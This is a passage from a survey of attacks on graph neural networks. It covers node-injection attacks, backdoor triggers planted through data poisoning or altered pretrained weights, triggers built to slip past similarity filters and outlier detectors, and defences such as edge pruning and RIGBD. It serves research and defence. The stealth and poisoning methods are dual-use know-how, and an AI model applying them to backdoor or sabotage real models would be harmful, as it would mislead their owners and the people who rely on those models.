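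The proof assumes a fixed, linear model with no defence. It also treats one new node as equal to one changed edge, although a new node adds two edges and lets the attacker choose its features freely. Part of the advantage of adding nodes therefore comes from how changes count towards the budget.

The poisoning results do not show a clear advantage for injection. On Cora-ML, NIPA added 2% more nodes and about 320 edges, which lowered the GCN's accuracy by 7.0 points. Metattack lowered accuracy by 7.9 points by changing about 400 edges. The comparison is rough because the two studies split the data differently and NIPA does not optimise features.

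The next step in the argument is that optimising the features makes $w$ less and less like its target. Chen and colleagues define the homophily of a node as

$$h_u = \text{sim}\left(\sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\ X_u\right)$$

where sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine and $d_u$ is the degree of $u$. This compares a node's features with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. In their plots, injection created a group of nodes with unusually low homophily, while edge editing shifted the distribution only slightly.

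This makes node injection vulnerable to similarity filters such as GNNGuard. In the four-node example, a filter that cuts edges between values of opposite sign would disconnect the new node. A new node with a positive value would pass the filter, but it could not push node 1's average below zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with such a filter, injection does no more damage than the edge editing it imitates. The proof assumes that each node's features reveal its class exactly, so a model could classify the nodes without the graph. With three classes, for example, every node in the first class has the features (1, −0.5, −0.5). The filter's threshold is the lowest similarity between any two linked nodes in the *clean* graph. That graph is available in an evasion attack, but the owner of a poisoned graph may have no clean copy to compute the threshold from.

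The experiments support the claim better than the proof does. On Cora, five injection attacks lowered the accuracy of the best similarity filter only from 85.7% to between 83% and 84%. Chen and colleagues then gave the attacks a new objective:

$$\min_{G'}\ \mathcal{L}_{atk}(f_{\theta^*}(G')) - \lambda \frac{1}{|V_{atk}|}\sum_{u \in V_{atk}} h_u$$

The second term rewards similarity between the injected nodes $V_{atk}$ and their neighbours, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With this homophily constraint, the same five attacks lowered the best filter's score to between 42% and 57%, below the 61.8% of a model that ignored the edges. The constraint also made the attacks slightly less damaging to a GCN without a defence.

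This exposure therefore only hinders attackers who ignore it, much as the filters against edge editing only hinder attackers who ignore them. Other defences were more effective. The most robust models, which also used normalisation and training on deliberately altered features, kept at least 75% accuracy on Cora. The best of them was more accurate than the model without edges on all four graphs in the untargeted tests, but less accurate on three of the four in the targeted tests.

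### JANUS and nodes that look genuine

Zhang and colleagues consider similarity to neighbours too crude a test of whether a node looks genuine. Their evasion attack, JANUS, uses two other constraints. The first penalises a new node whose features are far from those of well-connected real nodes near the target. The second trains a neural network to distinguish real parts of the graph from altered ones, and pushes the attack towards structures that this network classifies as real. The attacker cannot see inside the victim's model but can query it, and uses reinforcement learning to increase the model's errors.

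The table gives a GCN's error rate when each attack could add one node with one edge per target.

| Data set | No attack | Best earlier attack | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.1% | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Citeseer | 25.1% | 50.3% | 66.9% |
| Amazon Photo | 17.8% | 34.1% | 41.0% |
| Pubmed | 21.9% | 73.4% | 89.5% |
| OGB-Products | 23.2% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found no trade-off between stealth and damage. When they removed both constraints, the error rate on Citeseer fell from 66.9% to 43.2%, even though the GCN had no defence to evade. They conclude that stealth makes the attack stronger. The constraints may instead help the program search, because there are vast numbers of possible feature combinations and those of real nodes are a good place to start. Lan and Yuan use a similar shortcut in TIRBA, an evasion attack from 2026. It steers the new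 node's features towards the average of the class that the victim's model ranks second most likely, and reached an error rate of nearly 94% on Pubmed with one node and one edge.

To measure stealth, Zhang and colleagues ran an outlier detector on the features of OGB-Products. Its AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, was 0.48 on JANUS's nodes and 0.90 on nodes from an older attack with the homophily constraint. A detector trained on examples of JANUS's nodes would be a harder test than this general-purpose one.

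The tests against defences also used far larger budgets. On Citeseer, the attack added 1,000 nodes with two edges each to a graph of 3,327 nodes. GNNGuard then misclassified 60.4% of targets, compared with 49.6% under the older attack with the homophily constraint. The graph's owner might well notice it growing by 30%, even if each new node looked natural.

### PEANUT: one query and no surrogate

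Many injection attacks first train a surrogate model or query the victim model repeatedly. PEA, the evasion attack in *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026), needs no surrogate and only one query, which returns the victim model's scores for every node.

The new nodes have only zeros as features, so they contribute no information of their own. Instead they act as relays. In the first step of message passing, a new node collects information from the real nodes linked to it, and in the second it sends the mixture back. For a linear model with two steps, the size of the resulting change in the real nodes' scores is

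$$\lVert S_v S_v^\top X \Theta \rVert_F^2$$

where $S_v$ holds the weights of the new edges, $\Theta$ holds the model's weights, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The budget limits the sum of the squared edge weights. Under that limit, the change is largest when the edge weights follow the dominant eigenvector of $HH^\top$, where $H = X\Theta$. Roughly, this eigenvector describes the strongest pattern that the nodes have in common. The attacker does not know $H$, so PEA uses the model's scores in its place.

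Kohli and Sikdar tested the attack on a linear model that scored 86.9% on Cora without an attack. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost. ATDGIA, from Chen and colleagues' study, was the strongest of the four established attacks in this test.

| New nodes | ATDGIA | Random edge weights | PEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (1%) | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 135 (5%) | 28.3 | 33.3 | 41.6 |
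| 270 (10%) | 37.9 | 56.4 | 58.7 |

Random weights caused most of the damage, so the eigenvector explains only a small part of it. Fractional edge weights probably explain more. A budget of 1 allows one edge of weight 1 or a hundred edges of weight 0.1, because the squared weights add up to 1 in both cases. The hundred edges have ten times the total weight and reach a hundred nodes. This budget does not cap each node's degree in the usual way, so the comparison with ordinary injection attacks is uneven.

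It also suggests a simple defence, which is to check the input before the model uses it, as Kohli and Sikdar recommend. A graph of citations or friendships should not contain an edge of weight 0.1. The check is harder for graphs whose edges normally have weights, such as the road networks used in traffic forecasting.

PEA also complicates the link between attack strength and homophily. The nodes it adds cause damage by mixing the real nodes' information and have no misleading features of their own.

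### When the new node needs readable text

The attacks described so far choose a node's features directly, as a list of numbers. But in a citation network, an attacker would have to upload a paper, and the model's owner would decide how to turn its text into numbers. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of writing such a text, all of them evasion attacks. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora.

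| What the attacker adds | Before | After | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any list of numbers | 87.2% | 31.1% | No text |
| Text reconstructed from the best numbers | 87.2% | 65.8% | Incoherent |
| Text from a language model told to write something confusing | 87.2% | 80.8% | Readable |
| Text from a language model given a list of words to use | 86.5% | about 48% | Readable, within limits |

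Reconstructing the text fails because most lists of numbers do not correspond to sensible text. The homophily constraint helped by keeping the numbers closer to those of real papers.

The word-list method works when the owner's features record which words appear. A text's length limits how many harmful words it can contain. Suppose the target contains $k$ words from the vocabulary, the new text contains $m$, and a filter requires a cosine similarity above $c$. The new text must share more than $c\sqrt{mk}$ words with the target, which leaves only the rest for harmful words from other classes. With $k = 20$ and $c = 0.5$, a text of 10 vocabulary words has room for 2 harmful words, and a text of 40 has room for 25. But the more words Lei and colleagues prescribed, the fewer of them the language model included. On Cora and Citeseer, the attack was strongest at about 10% of the 500-word vocabulary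 and weaker beyond that.

The owner can also respond easily by changing how the texts are processed. When Lei and colleagues switched from word lists to a neural text encoder, accuracy under the same attack rose from about 48% to 78%. They also replaced the GNN with a language model that read the texts directly. Because this model did not use a paper's neighbours, injected nodes could not affect it. It classified 89.8% of papers correctly on Pubmed but only 67.9% on Cora, where falling back on it would mean a substantial loss of accuracy.

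Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Black Box*, report a stronger text attack, again on an already trained model. GPT-4o-mini writes several candidate texts on the graph's general topic, and the attacker keeps the one least similar to the target and its important neighbours. On a network of fitness products, adding five nodes with one link each caused errors on 73% of targets for a GCN and 79% for a model with a similarity filter, compared with 33% and 50% for random on-topic text. On a network of history books, the new method did no better than random text against the GCN (both about 25%) and slightly better against the filter (33% compared with 29%).

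Surprisingly, the filter did worse than the plain GCN, probably because texts on the same topic are similar enough to pass it even when they belong to different classes. This weakens Chen and colleagues' premise that harmful nodes must look out of place.

GRAPHTEXTACK uses text-level injection for poisoning. Ma and colleagues generate many candidate nodes, each with its own links and text, and score them by how much they disturb the model's predictions and how much influence they have in the graph. They combine and randomly alter the best candidates over several rounds, add the top one to the graph, and repeat the process for the next node. The attack did more damage than 12 others across five data sets. It needs no surrogate model, but the attacker has to query a working model to plan nodes that will enter the graph before training. The attack therefore best suits a model whose owner regularly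 retrains it on new data.

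## Triggers in graphs

In an attack on images, the trigger can be a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, but a graph has no corner because its nodes have no particular order. If three nodes are linked in a row, for example, the positions of the 1s in the adjacency matrix depend on whether the middle node is numbered 1, 2 or 3, but the graph and a GNN's output stay the same. An attacker therefore cannot define a trigger by its position in the matrix and has to build it from properties that don't change when the nodes are renumbered, such as links and features. Chen and colleagues define a trigger as the links and features that injected nodes add to the graph.

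### One random subgraph for every input

The simplest trigger is a small subgraph that is the same in every graph the attacker modifies. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tested this on graph classification. To insert a trigger of $t$ nodes, the attacker picks $t$ random nodes in a graph and rewires the links among them to match the trigger. The attacker does this to a few training graphs, gives them the target label, and later inserts the same subgraph into test graphs.

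A trigger with $t$ nodes and $e$ edges has a density of $\rho = 2e/(t(t-1))$, the share of its node pairs that are linked. An owner could easily search for a complete subgraph, which has a density of 1. Zhang and colleagues instead linked each pair of trigger nodes at random with probability $\rho$. Their standard trigger had a density of 0.8 and a fifth as many nodes as the average graph in the data set. On their Twitter data, the trigger had 13 nodes and about 62 edges. They poisoned 5% of the training graphs.

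Each Bitcoin graph shows a transaction and the transactions it exchanges money with, and the model decides whether the transaction is illicit. The Twitter graphs show users and their contacts, and the task is to find fake accounts. Each COLLAB graph shows a researcher and their co-authors, and the model predicts the researcher's field. The table gives the share of test graphs from other classes that the model put in the target class.

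| Data set | No trigger | Trigger only in training | Trigger only in test graphs | Trigger in both (ASR) | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 40% | 45% | 51% | 78% | 73%, 70% |
| Twitter | 19% | 28% | 24% | 82% | 71%, 69% |
| COLLAB | 25% | 37% | 52% | 75% | 78%, 75% |

The "only in test graphs" column is a control in which the model is clean, so any success there is evasion. On Twitter, the backdoor added 58 percentage points to the success rate of evasion alone. On COLLAB it added only 23, partly because the target class had the most training graphs and was the class the model usually predicted when it was wrong.

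Zhang and colleagues also generated a new random subgraph of the same size and density for every Twitter graph. The ASR was 81%, almost the same as with a single fixed trigger. The model had evidently learned to recognise a family of similar shapes.

### A generator that fits the trigger to the input

A fixed trigger is not adapted to the graph it goes into, and it gives a defender a shared pattern to look for. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) introduces GTA, an attack that trains a generator to design a trigger subgraph for each input. The attacker alters the weights of a pre-trained GNN and publishes it. The victim then adds a classifier and trains the combination on their own task. This set-up has no poisoning rate, but the attacker needs some data from the victim's task, usually 1% of the data set in the paper's tests.

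The generator starts from a subgraph of the input. It computes a vector describing each node and its surroundings, and turns these vectors into the trigger's features. It links two trigger nodes if their vectors, after a learned transformation, have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The attacker then finds the subgraph of the input that needs the fewest edge changes to match the trigger, and replaces it with the trigger. Since the trigger depends on the subgraph it replaces, the attack alternates between generating a trigger and choosing its location.

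The attacker does not know which classifier the victim will add, and therefore works with the GNN's representations:

$$\ell_{atk} = \mathbb{E}\,\Delta\big(f_\theta(m(G; g_t)),\, f_\theta(G')\big), \qquad \ell_{ret} = \mathbb{E}\,\Delta\big(f_\theta(G),\, f_{\theta_0}(G)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between two representations. In the first loss, $m(G; g_t)$ is a graph from another class with the trigger $g_t$ inserted, and $G'$ is a graph from the target class. A low value of this loss means the model represents triggered graphs much like target-class graphs. The second loss keeps the altered model $f_\theta$ close to the original $f_{\theta_0}$ on clean graphs.

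Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two universal triggers. The simpler one was a complete subgraph whose nodes all had the same optimised features. The other had optimised links and separate features for each node. The first three rows of the table cover graph classification and the last two cover node classification.

| Task | Complete subgraph (ASR) | Optimised universal trigger (ASR) | GTA (ASR) | Clean accuracy before GTA | Loss under GTA, in points |
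|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 86.5% | 0.0 |
| Compounds active against HIV (AIDS) | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 93.9% | 1.4 |
| Toxic compounds | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% | 95.4% | 0.4 |
| Bitcoin transactions | 52.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 0.9 |
| Facebook pages | 42.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% | 83.8% | 2.4 |

Fitting the trigger to the input helped most in node classification, where the surroundings vary more. It is less clear how much of the attack's success comes from a backdoor. The published procedure for graph classification updates the weights only to reduce $\ell_{ret}$, which is already zero for the original model, so the formulas do not explain how the weights learn the trigger. Testing the same triggers on the unaltered model, as Zhang and colleagues did, would show how much of that success is evasion.

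A trigger that works on a graph may also be impossible to create in reality. For Android malware, the graph records which functions in an app call which others, and the app has to keep working after the attack. Xi and colleagues therefore limited their changes to adding calls that do nothing and raising the counts of certain instructions. On a data set of 211 apps, the ASR was 96.2%, compared with 100% without these limits. The altered apps still worked when the researchers installed them. There is no comparable check for molecules, and Xi and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether a compound with the altered graph exists.

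### Similar neighbours and well-chosen nodes

GTA's generator can also produce triggers for ordinary data poisoning, and later papers use it this way. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that this required many poisoned nodes. On OGB-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, GTA reached an ASR of 37% with 80 poisoned nodes and needed 2,400 to reach 95%. Random subgraphs achieved under 0.1% with 80 nodes. The triggers also looked unlike the nodes they were attached to, so the similarity filters that catch careless edge edits could also catch them.

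Their own attack, UGBA, starts by choosing which nodes to poison. The attacker trains a GCN and sorts the nodes outside the target class into clusters by their representations. Each node $v$ then gets a score

$$m(v) = \lVert h_v - h_c \rVert + \lambda \cdot \deg(v)$$

where $h_v$ is the node's representation, $h_c$ is the centre of its cluster and $\lambda$ sets the weight of its degree. A low score marks a typical node with few edges. If the trigger works on typical nodes, it should work on similar ones, and a false label on a node with few edges does less damage to clean accuracy. (The paper says the attack takes the *highest* scores. This appears to be a slip, because it would select unusual nodes with many edges.)

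A small neural network then takes the features of each chosen node as input and outputs a trigger of up to three nodes. The training loss includes a penalty of $\max(0, T - \text{sim}(j,k))$ for every edge inside the trigger and for the edge that attaches the trigger to the chosen node. Here $\text{sim}(j,k)$ is the cosine similarity of the two nodes that the edge joins, and the penalty is zero when this similarity is at least the threshold $T$.

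With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, UGBA reached an ASR of 96.6%, compared with 75.0% for GTA. Clean accuracy was 64.1%, down from 65.5%. When Dai and colleagues deleted the edges between the least similar nodes, GTA's ASR fell to almost zero and UGBA's only to 93.1%.

Stating these budgets as a share of all nodes understates how much of the training signal the attacker controls. Ten poisoned nodes are under 0.4% of Cora's nodes, but only about a tenth of the nodes have labels. Since the attacker gives each poisoned node a label, the attacker supplies about 4% of the labels the model learns from.

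### Trigger nodes that pass for ordinary ones

UGBA's similarity rule ignores the size of features, because cosine similarity compares only the direction of two feature vectors. For example, (1, 2) and (50, 100) have a similarity of 1. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that UGBA's trigger nodes had unusually large features, which are easy for a model to learn but also easy for an outlier detector to find.

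DPGBA, an attack by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, adds a second network that learns to tell trigger nodes from real ones, while the generator learns to fool it. This network's examples of real nodes are all typical ones, because otherwise the generator could fool it by imitating the most unusual nodes in the data.

Ordinary-looking triggers were harder for the victim's model to learn. Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore added a loss that pulls the representations of triggered nodes towards each other and those of the target class. They also gave more weight to nodes on which the trigger did not yet work. The table compares attacks that use triggers of up to three nodes. The number of poisoned nodes rises with the size of the graph, from 10 to 40, 160 and 565. Each cell gives the ASR, then clean accuracy. "Random subgraph" is a version of the attack by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, adapted to node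 classification.

| Data set | No attack | Random subgraph | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | –, 83.9% | 45.3%, 83.2% | 91.6%, 83.6% | 95.1%, 83.5% | 96.7%, 83.6% |
| Pubmed | –, 85.1% | 34.4%, 84.6% | 88.1%, 84.9% | 92.5%, 85.2% | 92.6%, 85.1% |
| Flickr | –, 46.0% | 0.0%, 45.8% | 88.6%, 45.0% | 94.9%, 45.4% | 96.4%, 45.9% |
| OGB-arxiv | –, 65.9% | 43.4%, 65.9% | 92.5%, 65.8% | 98.2%, 65.3% | 95.1%, 65.6% |

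Without a defence, DPGBA offers little advantage over UGBA, but outlier detection cut the ASR of GTA and UGBA to zero and left DPGBA's above 90%. However, the detector in the main test flags nodes that an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) reconstructs poorly. This suited DPGBA, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues had used a similar measure to choose the typical nodes for the generator to imitate. They report that the triggers also got past several other detectors.

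### Changing features and leaving the edges alone

All these triggers add or alter edges, and an edge is either present or absent. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPEAR* that this makes edges the weak point. Four attacks (random subgraphs, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) each failed against at least one of three defences in their tests on OGB-arxiv. Their own attack, SPEAR, changes only the features of existing nodes.

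Features have something that nodes lack, which is a fixed order. Column 17 of the feature matrix means the same thing for every node, so an attacker can put the trigger in the same place each time, much like the corner of an image. SPEAR uses the columns that matter most to a surrogate model. It measures the importance of feature $m$ by

$$\phi(m) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{m\}} \binom{|D|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(r(S\cup\{m\}) - r(S)\big)$$

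where $D$ is the set of all features and $r(S)$ measures how well the surrogate predicts from the features in $S$ alone. The formula averages how much $m$ adds to every possible set of other features. Suppose there are two features, and $r$ is 0 with neither, 4 with $a$, 2 with $b$ and 5 with both. Then $a$ adds 4 on its own and 3 to $b$, so its importance is 3.5. For $b$, the figures are 2 and 1, and the importance is 1.5.

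In SPEAR, the attacker limits how many features to change and excludes those that can't be changed without being noticed, such as credit records. The attack poisons nodes whose class the surrogate model is unsure of, because features that clearly indicate a node's class would compete with the trigger. A generator calculates the change for each node from the features of its neighbourhood, and an additional loss term keeps the change small.

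This approach avoids suspicious edges, but the attacker must be able to edit existing users' profiles. Opening new accounts only lets an attacker add trigger nodes.

### Triggers with correct labels

The attacks described so far also give poisoned samples a false label, which an owner might notice. A clean-label attacker can only poison samples that already belong to the target class. This is harder because the model can learn to predict the label without using the trigger.

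*Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents CGBA, which poisons target-class nodes that a surrogate model classifies with low confidence, preferring those with few edges. The attack writes the same values into the same 5% of features in every poisoned node. It selects the features that matter most for these nodes and optimises the values to raise the surrogate's confidence in the target class. Other loss terms keep each node similar to its neighbours and to its original version.

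Xia and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training nodes in Cora and Citeseer and 1% in Pubmed. The table gives results for a GCN. The random trigger is a graph-classification attack that they adapted to nodes.

| Data set | Random clean-label trigger (ASR) | CGBA (ASR) | Clean accuracy, before and after CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 61.7% | 98.9% | 86.4%, 86.2% |
| Citeseer | 40.6% | 98.9% | 75.8%, 75.4% |
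| Pubmed | 47.2% | 96.7% | 87.0%, 87.1% |

These results probably overstate the backdoor's effect. The surrogate learned from clean data, so a trigger that raises the surrogate's confidence in the target class might also fool a clean model, which would be evasion. Xia and colleagues' result tables do not include a clean model tested on triggered nodes, so readers cannot separate the two effects.

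In graph classification, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Stealthy Yet Effective* that using correct labels made every attack they tried harder to detect but less successful. Their attack, DPSBA, is designed to regain the lost success while staying hard to detect. It poisons target-class graphs that a surrogate model has difficulty classifying, and generates the trigger's links and features separately. The generators are trained to fool two networks, one that detects unnatural links and another that detects unnatural features.

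### Triggers taken from the graph itself

An attacker can start with real nodes instead of generating trigger nodes that resemble them. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) argues that the usual generators are too simple to produce varied structures, because they are shallow networks that rely heavily on the features of a single node. Its attack trains a GCN on the clean graph, sorts the node representations into $K$ clusters and picks a representative subgraph from each. The attacker then optimises a set of triggers, starting from these $K$ subgraphs.

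EUMC, an attack presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses subgraphs of the attacked graph as triggers for several target labels at once. It keeps a pool of subgraphs and measures how attaching each one shifts the model's class probabilities. A subgraph that already pushes nodes towards a class becomes a trigger for that class. To attack a node, the attacker picks a suitable trigger for the desired label from the pool and attaches it.

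Targeting several labels is difficult because the model has to learn a separate association for each. If an attacker spread 565 poisoned nodes evenly over the 40 classes of OGB-arxiv, each class would get about 14. Starting from subgraphs that are already predictive of a class should leave the model less to learn.

### What changes between nodes, graphs and links

In node classification, the trigger is next to its target and only has to outweigh the other nodes within a few steps. GTA is an exception because it aims to change the predicted class of every unlabelled node within reach of the trigger. Its ASR rose with trigger size up to a point, then fell slightly. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because the number of nodes to change eventually grows faster than the trigger's influence.

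In graph classification, the trigger has to change the representation of the whole graph, which combines information from all its nodes. Wang and colleagues say that attackers often use larger or rarer subgraphs for this reason. But GTA succeeded with triggers of only a few nodes on malware graphs averaging 606 nodes.

In link prediction, the attacker wants the model to predict an edge between two nodes. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (2024) uses a single trigger node. This node has a value of 1 for the $k$ features that are least often 1 in the training data, and 0 for all others. In a citation graph, this would be a paper containing only the $k$ rarest words. Training on poisoned data teaches the model to associate the trigger node with linked pairs.

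### Where to put the trigger

Zhang, Jia and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which nodes of a graph to rewire into the trigger. The table gives the ASR.

| Data set | Random nodes | Nodes with the most edges | Nodes with the fewest edges | Most densely linked nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 78% | 78% | 83% | 82% |
| Twitter | 82% | 68% | 55% | 28% |
| COLLAB | 76% | 76% | 74% | 76% |

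The trigger's position mattered a great deal on Twitter and hardly at all on COLLAB, although the graphs in the two data sets have similar average sizes and densities. A plausible explanation for the 28% is that the trigger is itself dense, so placing it among nodes that are already densely linked changes the graph little and gives the model little signal to learn. That does not explain why the same placement barely affected the attack on COLLAB.

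Later attacks use a model to choose where to place the trigger. *No Matter What You Do* (2024) describes two of them. Exp-BA uses an explanation tool to rank nodes by their importance to a trained model's prediction, then replaces the highest-ranked nodes with the trigger. Motif-Backdoor combines measures of a node's importance in the graph with tests of how a stand-in model's output changes when the node is removed. DPSBA runs a similar removal test on only the nodes with the most edges, which takes less computation. GTA instead aims to place the trigger where it changes the graph least.

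The position of a feature trigger is the set of feature columns the attacker changes. Xia and colleagues found that triggers worked better when placed in important features than in random ones, especially when the attacker could change only a few.

### When the trigger also occurs naturally

A small subgraph used as a trigger is more likely to appear in clean data than a bright pixel in a corner that is always dark. On the Bitcoin data, the size rule of Zhang, Jia and colleagues gives a trigger of three nodes, which can only form a single edge, a path or a triangle. All of these shapes are common in ordinary transaction graphs.

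How often the trigger occurs in clean graphs should affect whether a model learns the backdoor. Suppose a training set has 1,000 graphs, and the attacker inserts the trigger into 50 of them and gives them the target label. Half of the clean graphs also have that label. If the trigger occurs in 1% of the clean graphs, about 60 graphs contain it and 55 of them have the target label, so the trigger predicts the label 92% of the time. If it occurs in 40% of the clean graphs, 430 graphs contain it and 240 have the target label, so it predicts the label only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that still learned to predict the target label from the trigger would misclassify about 20% of all clean inputs.

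Experiments mostly suggest that triggers work better when they differ from the graphs' usual structure. *Motif-Backdoor* (2022) chooses its trigger among motifs, small subgraphs such as triangles that recur in many graphs. Wang and colleagues found that rare motifs gave a higher ASR than a common one but were easier to detect. Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that random subgraphs outperformed ones with more natural structure. They also varied the density of the Twitter graphs by deleting edges, and the ASR dipped when the graphs had the same density as the trigger, 0.3.

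The Bitcoin attack still worked, with an ASR of 78%, compared with 51% for a clean model given the same triggers. Clean accuracy fell by only three points. The model probably learned how the inserted shape changes the graph around it, for example by linking transactions that would normally have no direct link. If it had learned only to detect a path or a triangle, it would have misclassified many more clean graphs.

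A naturally occurring subgraph can be part of a trigger, but its shape alone is not the trigger. This fits Chen and colleagues' definition, which includes the trigger's features and its links to the rest of the graph. Even that definition is too narrow for attacks that use a generator, because each node gets a different subgraph and only the rule that produces it stays constant. DPGBA's trigger nodes can look ordinary individually and still work, because the generator fits each one to its target.

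If the complete pattern appears in a clean graph and the backdoored model predicts the target label but a clean model doesn't, the pattern has activated the backdoor by accident, and the mistake counts against clean accuracy. If both models predict the target label, the pattern is ordinary evidence for that class.

### Backdoors in models that generate graphs

A graph diffusion model produces new graphs, such as candidate molecules for drug research, instead of labels. Training adds noise to real graphs step by step, for instance by randomly changing a molecule's atoms and bonds, and the model learns to reverse each step. To generate a graph, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually.

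A graph diffusion model generates graphs from noise, so there is no input graph to attach a trigger to, and the attacker has to put the trigger into the starting noise. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) describes such an attack, in which the attacker interferes with both training and generation. The backdoored model produces good ordinary graphs from normal noise, and the attacker's kind of graph when the trigger is present. The paper also proves that the model still treats all numberings of a graph's nodes alike, so checking for this property would not reveal the attack.

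Graph generation has no target label, so the natural equivalent of attack success rate (ASR) is the share of graphs generated from triggered noise that have the property the attacker wanted. The equivalent of clean accuracy is the quality of graphs generated from normal noise, which for molecules includes chemical validity.

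## Finding and removing triggers in graphs

Accuracy tests seldom reveal a backdoor, so most defences search the training graph for one. The defender has the poisoned graph but does not know which nodes are poisoned, what the trigger looks like or which label is the target. Each defence therefore relies on a trait that triggers supposedly have and ordinary nodes lack, and an attacker can try to build a trigger without that trait.

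### Dissimilar edges and outlying features

Prune, from Dai and colleagues, deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. UGBA evades it with trigger nodes whose features resemble those of the nodes they attach to. Outlier detection disconnects nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly, but DPGBA evades it with trigger nodes that look ordinary.

Both methods also flag many clean nodes. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, tested them on Cora under the GTA attack. Prune found every trigger node, but fewer than 1% of the nodes it flagged were triggers, compared with 8% for outlier detection. A real graph has far more edges between unlike nodes than an attacker would add, so such an edge is only weak evidence of an attack.

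Prune can also clean the graph used at test time, which seems to matter a great deal. GTA's ASR on Cora was 5% when Liu and colleagues used Prune during both training and testing, and 58% when Yang and colleagues used it only during training, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### Unstable predictions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, look for triggers by their effect on predictions rather than their appearance. The prediction for a poisoned node depends on the trigger, so deleting the edge between them should change the prediction sharply, while deleting an ordinary edge should change it little. They observed this pattern when they deleted edges one at a time in OGB-arxiv under the DPGBA attack.

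Testing every edge separately is slow in a dense graph. It also fails when two edges connect the trigger to the node, because the trigger still works through the second edge when the first is gone. Their defence, RIGBD, deletes edges at random instead:

1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph in the usual way, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Record the class probabilities $p_i$ that the model gives to each labelled node $i$.
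3. Delete each edge with probability $\beta$ and record the new probabilities $p_i^k$. Do this $K$ times, starting from the full graph each time. The main experiments use $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 20$.
4. Give each node the score $s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_i^k)$. The KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.
5. Sort the nodes by score and take the label of the top node as the target label. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have a different label, and flag the nodes above that point.
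6. Train a new model that learns the given labels of the other nodes but avoids giving the flagged nodes the target label.

If two edges connect a trigger to its node, both disappear in a quarter of the rounds on average. The chance that this happens at least once in 20 rounds is 99.7%. With three edges, the chance that all three disappear in the same round at least once is 93%.

In steps 2 and 3, the model ignores each node's own features when it combines those of its neighbours. Suppose a node has the value 0 and its four neighbours each have the value 1. If the average includes the node, it is 4/5 = 0.8, and deleting two edges lowers it to 2/3 ≈ 0.67. If the average excludes the node, it is 1 before and after the deletion. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a clean node, random deletion leaves the expected result of one such message-passing step unchanged. They also show that large deviations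 from this result become less likely as more neighbours remain. The proof does not cover poisoned nodes, so the claim that their predictions change more than those of clean nodes rests on experiments.

Removing the flagged nodes from the training data, instead of training against them, cannot stop the part of DPGBA that works by evasion. Zhang and colleagues found that DPGBA's triggers partly fool even a model trained without triggers. The ASR on such a model was 34.7% on Cora, where random guessing would give 14.3%, and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, where it would give 2.5%.

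Removal also leaves in place any poisoned nodes the search missed. With two rounds and a deletion probability of 0.1, RIGBD found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv. Removing those nodes and retraining left an ASR of about 80%, while step 6 brought it down to 1.9%. The triggers are evidently similar enough that learning to resist a few of them helps against the rest.

With the standard settings, RIGBD reduced the attack success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to below 0.4% on all six data sets that Zhang and colleagues tried.

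### Where RIGBD fails

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* repeated the test on four data sets and added SPEAR, an attack that changes only features. RIGBD kept the ASR of the three subgraph attacks below 15%, but SPEAR's ASR stayed above 60% on every data set and reached almost 100% on Flickr, a network of images.

SPEAR puts its trigger in the poisoned node's own features, so the trigger remains whichever edges RIGBD removes. In experiments, deleting edges around SPEAR's poisoned nodes changed their predictions no more than it did for clean nodes. RIGBD's scoring step probably makes the problem worse, because it leaves out each node's own features.

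The results for subgraph attacks are also less settled than they look. The table gives the ASR that remained after RIGBD in four studies.

| Attack and data set | Zhang and colleagues | *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Cora | 0.0% | 9.7% | 57.7% | 99.6% |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| UGBA, Cora | 0.0% | 13.2% | 92.5% | 3.1% |
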